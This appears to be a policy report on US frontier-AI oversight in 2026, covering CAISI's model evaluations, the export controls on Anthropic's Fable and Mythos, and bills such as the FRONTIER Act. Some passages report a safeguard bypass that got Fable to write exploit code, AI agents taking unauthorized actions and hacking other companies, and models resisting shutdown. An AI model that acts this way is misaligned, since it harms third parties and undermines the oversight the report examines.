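V4 fell far behind on the first three benchmarks, none of which DeepSeek included in its own report. The questions in PortBench and the ARC test are not public, so contamination could explain part of the contrast. But these tests also measure different skills, and the science and mathematics benchmarks are close to saturation. The scores alone do not show how much each explanation contributes.

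The center chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It also reported that DeepSeek's V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the center only produces advocacy.

Even so, the eight-month figure depends on the center's choices. The testers capped the hacking tasks at 1 million tokens under their own weighting, and AISI's research suggests that a low cap can hide much of what the best models can do. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that the gap between the two countries widens in the center's chart but stays roughly constant in an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

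By July the gap looked smaller. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated a new Chinese model about equal overall to an OpenAI model released six months before it. In hacking, the Chinese model matched an Anthropic model that was only four months older. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that AISI had also found that open-weight models narrowed the gap in hacking during 2026.

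#### A joint test before a release

The center and AISI then tested Kimi K3 together. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27, after which nobody could recall it. The two organizations published their findings on July 23.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so that success suggests a danger to small, poorly protected networks rather than to well-defended ones. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Neither AISI nor CAISI could block the release, but businesses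 had a few days' warning of what the model could do.

### The troubles of 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that some people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the center still had no permanent director in early November.

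In June, administration officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The order made the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responsible for measuring models' hacking abilities in a classified process.

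Members of both parties objected. Republican Senator Ted Budd argued that public findings help researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, and he asked the White House in a letter to let the center publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Democratic Representative Ro Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the halt and the changes of leadership. He also asked whether the center would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, work the administration's own AI Action Plan had assigned it (Khanna, 2026).

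The halt was partial, because the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July. The center also continues to issue guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift," or how much an AI system helps a person accomplish something. The international guidance does not cover measuring uplift in detail.

The public knows much less about the center's tests of American models. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the center published at least five evaluations of Chinese systems. One of them, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, again found a Chinese model behind the American leaders. These reports use American models mainly for comparison, so most of the center's work under its voluntary agreements was out of public view even before June.

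#### Reporting to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that center officials were asked in the autumn to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the center but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force.

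Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons to suit the AI industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. As an office in a cabinet department, the center was never legally independent, but it had some practical distance from political staff because NIST scientists ran the tests and NIST reviewed what they published.

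Events earlier in the year give some support for a closer connection between the center and the White House. The center appears to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the government restricted them in June, but Transformer reported that the center's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Direct contact with senior officials could make its work harder for them to overlook. Informal contact, however, leaves no reliable record of what the White House asked the center to change or withhold. By November the arrangement had not brought a permanent director or a return to regular public reports.

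### How the UK institute compares

AISI does similar work and also lacks regulatory powers, so comparing the two helps separate the effects of weak authority from those of a small budget. Published budget figures look inconsistent. ABC News puts the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million and says AISI has almost six times as much.

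The two accounts differ because they include different funds. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology, because the center is spreading the loan over two years. A British budget of $80 million to $90 million fits both comparisons, since it is eight or nine times $10 million and between five and six times $15 million. The $10 million figure is a better guide to what the center can count on each year, because the loan covers only two years.

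In 2023, Anthropic requested a $15 million increase for NIST's AI work, which is as much as the center's entire funding in 2026, including the loan.

AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the American center. Both institutes need companies' consent to access unreleased models, and they have agreed to share research and testing. AISI has nevertheless had a more visible effect on recent releases. Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none.

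That is an imperfect measure of the center's work, because companies choose what to include in those documents and could not print classified findings. The joint work in 2025 also shows that the American team can find flaws that developers consider worth fixing. But if most of its recent discoveries are secret, neither Congress nor the public can judge whether the money is well spent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes more about American models than NIST's center does. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of AISI's tests. AISI has also disclosed an embarrassing failure in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine test.

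Britain's AISI publishes regularly despite its closeness to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. Britain's experience suggests that the American center could achieve more without regulatory powers if it had more staff, steadier leadership and permission to publish, although these changes would not oblige any company to act on its results.

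### What would writing the center into law change?

A statute would make the center harder to abolish or redirect, because a later administration would need Congress to repeal its duties. It could also guarantee the center a role in government decisions and let it hire outside the normal civil service rules. Three proposals in the current Congress would do this in different ways.

#### The AI Security and Innovation Act

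H.R. 9363, which Obernolte sponsored, would cost the least. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. SeedAI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group with an interest in federal AI policy, support it (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*).

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep the center at NIST and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. The center would test American and foreign systems, still relying on voluntary agreements with American developers. It could hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. The commerce secretary would have to appoint a director within three months.

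The bill would also give the center a channel to decision-makers that Congress could oversee, as an alternative to informal reporting. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy that it convened, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

Other provisions of the bill are weaker. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and the secretary could still dismiss a director who published too much, so the bill would not guarantee that the reports resume. It would also expire after five years.

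A confidentiality clause would limit the center's usefulness to regulators. If a developer gave the center information, no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate that developer's related activity. Companies might share more as a result. Anthropic argued in 2023 that measurement would enable regulation, but under this clause a regulator might have to gather the same evidence again. The text is unclear on whether the ban would cover the center's own test results. If it did, an agency might be unable to use them the way the FTC used NIST's face recognition tests against IntelliVision.

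Obernolte considers $20 million insufficient for the center's duties. At the committee meeting he offered an amendment to provide $100 million a year, then withdrew it and said it was too early to know the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported an increase. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a procedural rule that bars bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The bill would only authorize the money, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

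#### The Senate bill and the House draft

Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024. The new bill would make the center permanent and have NIST develop ways to simulate attacks on AI systems, defend against them and label AI-generated content. It would also create prize competitions, release at least 20 scientific datasets and expand hiring of AI experts, according to MeriTalk. It treats the center as part of a broad research program, whereas H.R. 9363 concentrates on security testing.

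The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would change the center most. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the bill would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029. That is ten times the center's 2026 appropriation and slightly more than AISI's budget.

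The draft would also move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would have it license independent verification organizations. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice. The center would decide who was competent to judge a frontier model, a regulatory power it has never had. The FRONTIER Act, from the same two sponsors, would later assign that job to a new under secretary. Most Democrats found the draft's preemption of state laws too broad, so the sponsors have tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

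### Should the center stay at NIST?

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that the center should "focus on what NIST is really good at," by which he meant standards that help AI spread through many industries. NIST also has statisticians, laboratories and established procedures for reviewing results before publication. Companies may find it easier to hand over an unprotected model to an agency that cannot punish them for what it finds.

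The main argument for moving the center is that the Commerce Department exists to promote business and economic growth, which Transformer notes can conflict with judging whether a product is safe. In the DeepSeek evaluation, the testers reported security flaws with care, but the secretary presented their work as proof that customers should buy American. If the center found an equally serious flaw in a leading American model, the same secretary would have a reason to play it down.

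Some House members have considered moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy has supercomputers and experience with national security research, while War knows more about military use and State about diplomacy. But a department that routinely handles secrets might publish even less than Commerce, and Energy has its own partnerships with AI companies. The Great American AI Act draft proposes moving the center to another part of Commerce, which would leave it under the same secretary.

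H.R. 9363 would postpone the question by allowing, but not requiring, the commerce secretary to study a transfer within the department or the creation of a separate agency there. The secretary, whose department has the conflict, would therefore decide whether to examine it.

The case for moving the center out of the Commerce Department depends on what Congress wants it to do. For voluntary testing and technical guidance, NIST's expertise is valuable, and a duty to publish would address much of the concern about independence. A move would not have prevented Burns's dismissal or the June halt, since both orders came from above the department. But if the center begins to license auditors, its decisions could cost American companies money, and the department's duty to promote those companies would become a much more serious conflict of interest.

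## What happened when the government intervened in 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market with a letter that took effect immediately. Two weeks later OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-5.6, at the White House's request. The United States had no frontier AI statute or regulator, so officials used export controls, an executive order and direct requests to the companies. Their decisions are the best available test of how well the country can govern frontier AI with its existing powers.

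### The June executive order

The administration had planned a voluntary system. Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May but postponed the ceremony hours beforehand, according to The Washington Times (2026). He said he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI (*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, in the newsletter binarybreakaway, 2026). An earlier draft asked companies for 90 days' access to new models before publication, and the final version asks for no more than 30 (*Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, Defense One, 2026).

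Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials.
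2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as power companies can use the model to strengthen their defenses.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer. The order does not mention CAISI, and the three lead agencies only have to consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director.

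One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The clause does not ban licensing, because another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later. Companies could not have sued to enforce the order's voluntary approach, because the order creates no rights against the government.

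### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

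#### What evidence did the government have?

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

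Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight completed it. If that is right, attackers could still get everything in the report from other models after Fable was withdrawn. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The comparison also does not address the reasonable worry that one gap in the safeguards may mean there are others. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so only the safeguards prevent the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, and that thousands of hours of testing had not found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of attack.

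CAISI's role is harder to reconstruct. Its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the order, according to Transformer. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reported, citing Wired, that talks that day ended without an agreement. CAISI's researchers eventually tested both the original and the improved safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that the researchers found both "extraordinarily strong." If this summary is fair, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the shutdown. But CAISI's public reports on its model reviews were on hold, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the results.

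#### Is using a model an export?

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department can notify a company in a private "is-informed" letter that it needs a license for particular transactions. The department has regularly used such letters to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never before to restrict access this broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

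The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two sources of authority Lutnick cited. The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a separate regulation, covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's order applied to foreign nationals from every country, whatever they used the models for.

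The larger difficulty is that people who use Fable never receive the model; they send it prompts over the internet and get replies. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

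Commerce could argue that access amounts to a transfer because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument strained. Commerce's ban on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing compiled software a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to Fable one.

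#### How access returned

Lutnick granted the first exemption on June 26, letting certain trusted partners approved by the government use Mythos again. Mythos therefore came back before Fable, even though it had fewer safeguards. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on July 1.

DW reported that Lutnick ended the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, based on a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

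Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, to provide staff to work alongside the testers and computing power for government research, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. Some of this continued existing work, but Anthropic negotiated the package while it needed the government's permission to sell its best product. No rule requires its competitors to make the same commitments.

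### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. An anonymous source told Axios that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that it was starting with a small group at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this arrangement was "not our preferred long-term model," according to Tom's Hardware.

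The public launch followed on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), again citing an anonymous source, reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after tests by CAISI and meetings with officials. The source added that OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A White House official rejected the "green light" description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

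Both accounts can be accurate. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but the government had just shown that it could remove a competitor's model in an evening. A company in that position might treat a request much like an order, whatever officials intended.

On August 4, three days after the 60-day deadline, the administration met with companies to review the voluntary framework promised in the June order. The participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would not publish it, which displeased smaller AI laboratories. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but there is less reason to withhold the procedure. A small company cannot easily plan a release around rules it has not seen, and the public has no way to check whether the government follows them.

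### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other companies, Trump signed a one-page accord with the leaders of six companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

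The signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the safeguards and a committee of independent directors oversee everything. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding." No federal agency licenses the auditors, so their independence depends largely on the companies that hire them.

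Officials added deadlines on December 3. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by January 31 as well. The deadlines make broken promises easier to notice, but there is no penalty for missing them.

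Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate federal work on AI. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads the force, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other members named were FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Neither Clayton nor the other three head an agency whose main work is testing AI models.

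The force has 120 days to report, so its deadline would be February 1, 2027 if the count began with the announcement. No report had appeared by December 5. The force's link to law enforcement is the Justice Department's own task force, which must serve as the department's main contact with it, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

The force's name follows the administration's new term for AI, which Trump made official for federal agencies in an order on September 29. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same systems as the old one, so it gives developers no new duties. Trump has since said the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory. The commission would probably need a formal rulemaking to bind companies, and companies could challenge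 the rule as compelled speech, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

| Measure in 2026 | Legally binding on | What a company risks by not complying |
|---|---|---|
| Early-access order, June 2 | Federal agencies | Nothing under the order |
| Export control letter, June 12 | Anthropic, until June 30 | Civil or criminal penalties |
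| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June | Nobody | No stated penalty |
| White House accord, September 29 | Nobody | Nothing under the accord, but the FTC can pursue false public claims |
| Terminology order, September 29 | Federal agencies | Nothing |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 4 | Nobody, though its members keep their own agencies' powers | Nothing directly |

### Did the existing powers work?

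Commerce used export controls to restrict Fable three days after its release, far faster than any rulemaking. But export law controls who receives a technology, and the danger described in Amazon's report was what any user might do with Fable. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital lost access. The ban applied to everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. A power to order a specific repair or suspend one feature would have suited the problem better.

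The government also treated similar companies differently. Anthropic received a binding order after its release, whereas OpenAI received a request before its release. The difference may reflect the evidence, since Amazon had reported a flaw in Fable. But Just Security noted a suspicion that officials were targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Commerce could have countered that suspicion by publishing its reasons, but even the letter became public only when Bloomberg obtained it on June 16.

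Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, and a court challenge would have been difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, so companies generally cannot contest them as arbitrary, but they can still argue that an agency exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on that ground on June 23. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, before the case could help the company much. Unless a court rejects the department's legal theory, the department could use it again.

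#### The administration's case

Trump's main argument is that restrictions could "stifle" a technology in which the United States is competing with China. He also says companies understand that they must police themselves (Hindustan Times, *Self-policing, internal checks*). The White House denied that the June order amounted to oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

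The events of June give this approach some support. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible. Both happened within three weeks. Officials could also adjust their response as they learned more, which would be harder under a statute with a fixed test. Because scores on hacking tests depend heavily on the token budget, a threshold that Congress wrote in June might have been out of date by December.

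#### The critics' case

Critics say decisions depended on who had influence with the president. Transformer attributed the Anthropic order to a struggle for influence among Sacks, Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Lutnick and several business leaders. It reported that Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer relied partly on anonymous sources and Politico's reporting, so its account of who persuaded whom is much less certain than the documented facts, such as Lutnick's signature and the dates of his letters.

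Access to the president does not fully explain Fable's return, because Anthropic also had to build a technical fix, which CAISI tested. But the government never published the standard the fix had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether Fable returned because it was safe enough or because Anthropic had won over the right officials. The same uncertainty could hurt the administration if a model it had informally cleared later caused serious harm.

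Existing law offers a more consistent method. Mayer Brown points out that once Commerce had identified the technical features of concern, it could publish a temporary control that applied to every developer. The department would still have to show that using a model counts as an export. Anthropic objected to the June order but says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. OpenAI has also asked for a repeatable process. Both companies would benefit from predictable rules, but the White House cannot create a statutory process without Congress.

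## What would a new federal AI regulator do?

If Congress created an AI regulator, companies would know in advance which official could restrict a model, what evidence that would require, and how to appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI did not know any of this in June 2026. Proposals range from a registry of developers to an agency that approves every new frontier model. The most detailed proposal now in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give several of these powers to a new office at the Commerce Department.

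### Earlier proposals

The lawyer Andrew Tutt's law review article *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) made an early case for a federal regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. He argued that complex algorithms resemble medicines because both can cause harm that their makers do not foresee and that courts struggle to trace. The agency would sort algorithms by risk and keep the most dangerous ones off the market until it had reviewed them.

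In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke the licenses. OpenAI had a financial interest in this proposal, since a license is a smaller financial burden for an established company than for a new competitor. Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

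Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework in September 2023 that called for an independent body to license advanced general-purpose models. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would have checked whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

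In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would put the Department of Energy in charge of mandatory testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model on request, and could not release a model without taking part. The department would also draft a plan for permanent federal oversight.

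### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

A regulator could have any of six main powers. They differ in what they require of companies and in what the regulator must know to use them well.

| Power | What a company must do | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Identify itself and its owners | Which companies are above the threshold |
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and report incidents | What to ask for, and whether the answers are true |
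| Audit | Open its records and systems to an outside examiner | What a competent audit involves, and who is independent enough to do one |
| Licensing | Get permission to operate, and keep it | Which companies are competent, and what conduct should cost them the license |
| Approval before release | Wait for a decision on each new model | How much risk is acceptable, and whether each model stays within it |
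| Emergency order | Stop or change a particular model immediately | Whether that model is dangerous now |

Current proposals range from disclosure rules to much stricter controls, such as federal charters. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill from Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran that would give developers seven days to report events such as a model resisting shutdown. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious events within 48 hours. Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require companies to hold a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve theirs. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that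 high-risk systems would also be tested in isolated government facilities before release. A separate proposal would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

A regulator doesn't always need more knowledge to use a stronger power. An emergency order can take a product off the market in an hour, but it requires evidence about only one model. To approve models before release, the regulator would have to judge every model, including the harmless ones, and would need a general rule for how much risk is too much. No such rule exists for frontier models, and the tests that would support one are still unreliable.

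If a regulator cannot tell whether a model is safe, the model stays in the laboratory under approval power but stays on sale if the regulator has only emergency power. Choosing between the two powers is therefore partly a choice about whether the developer or the public should bear the consequences of poor measurement.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. It would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. All of these developers would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government within 72 hours about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it.

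Larger companies would have more duties. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would have to register, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. It would also send the government regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. A "very large" developer, for which the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

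A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test to leave the bottom tier. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research but sold nothing would therefore stay there, however capable its internal models were. It would not need a framework or an audit, though an emergency order could still apply to it.

#### Licensed auditors

Like the one in Illinois, the annual audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. IVOs would also judge whether the framework is good enough, which none of the state laws requires.

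To get a license, an IVO would submit its testing methods to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have to find the methods adequate and the organization independent of the AI industry. The IVO could then demand access to the developer's unredacted records, systems and staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that response is adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

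The bill does not itself require companies to make the changes an IVO recommends, but it requires the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan outlined revisions in November that would let federal officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards.

IVOs would measure a company against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $100 million, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $1 billion. If the chance were one in 100, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the same model would fail. Current tests cannot distinguish between those two probabilities.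 The definition also does not account for who receives the benefits and who suffers the disaster.

An IVO would have some reason to be strict, because it would lose its license if a model it had verified fell short, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem. But the developer chooses which IVO to hire, and few companies are big enough to need one, so losing a single client could cost an IVO much of its revenue. Bond-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks whose securities they rated paid them. The bill requires conflict-of-interest rules and an annual review of the IVO market by the Government Accountability Office. It also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one of the usual penalties for careless auditing.

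#### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, defined using the same casualty and damage figures as the state laws. The risk would have to involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, a model evading control, or certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. An order could cover the whole model or only some users, uses or missing safeguards, which would allow a narrower fix than the June shutdown of Fable. Orders would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its answers.

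The process has three steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing the secretary has to disclose the evidence and show that it supports the order.
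3. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, that lasts 90 days. Each renewal, also of up to 90 days, needs a fresh finding.

A company could therefore lose a model for 135 days before the secretary had to renew the order. For the first 45 days, until there is a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. After that, the company could ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to set the order aside as arbitrary or unlawful. If a provisional order ended after 18 days, as the export controls on Fable did, no court would consider whether the evidence justified it. The secretary wouldn't have to publish it either, because only final orders must be published, though Congress would receive a copy within three days.

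Defying an order would be expensive. The maximum civil penalty is $10 million per violation, and each day counts separately. A company that kept a suspended model online for the full 45 days of a provisional order could owe:

45 days × $10 million = $450 million

That figure is for one violation, and the total could reach $900 million if the company also broke a separate restriction, for instance by continuing to use the model internally. The smallest company in the top tier earns an average of about $4.6 million a day, so the fine would exceed its revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay about 7 percent of its daily revenue, which it might tolerate for a while. Its executives would find the criminal penalty harder to ignore, since anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs others to, could spend up to ten years in prison. Breaches of the bill's reporting and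 audit duties carry smaller fines, mostly up to $1 million a day.

#### State laws

The preemption clause would apply only to catastrophic risk. It would stop states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for public disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and apply general laws on matters such as fraud. The word "new" is ambiguous, and a state might argue that duties already in force are not new.

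The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the one in the Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft that would have preempted many state rules on how companies build AI models. The draft's preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), while the FRONTIER Act's has no end date.

### Weak points in the design

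The new under secretary would write the rules, license the IVOs and receive the incident reports, yet the bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, whereas the department's other under secretaries are appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The Constitution lets Congress authorize department heads to appoint officials they supervise, so this is probably lawful, but senators would have no chance to question the nominee in public.

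The bill doesn't authorize any money for the office or give it special authority to hire experts. The office could charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registration. The bill also never mentions CAISI, which would have licensed the IVOs under the June draft. Trahan's November revisions would establish an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department for the under secretary to run.

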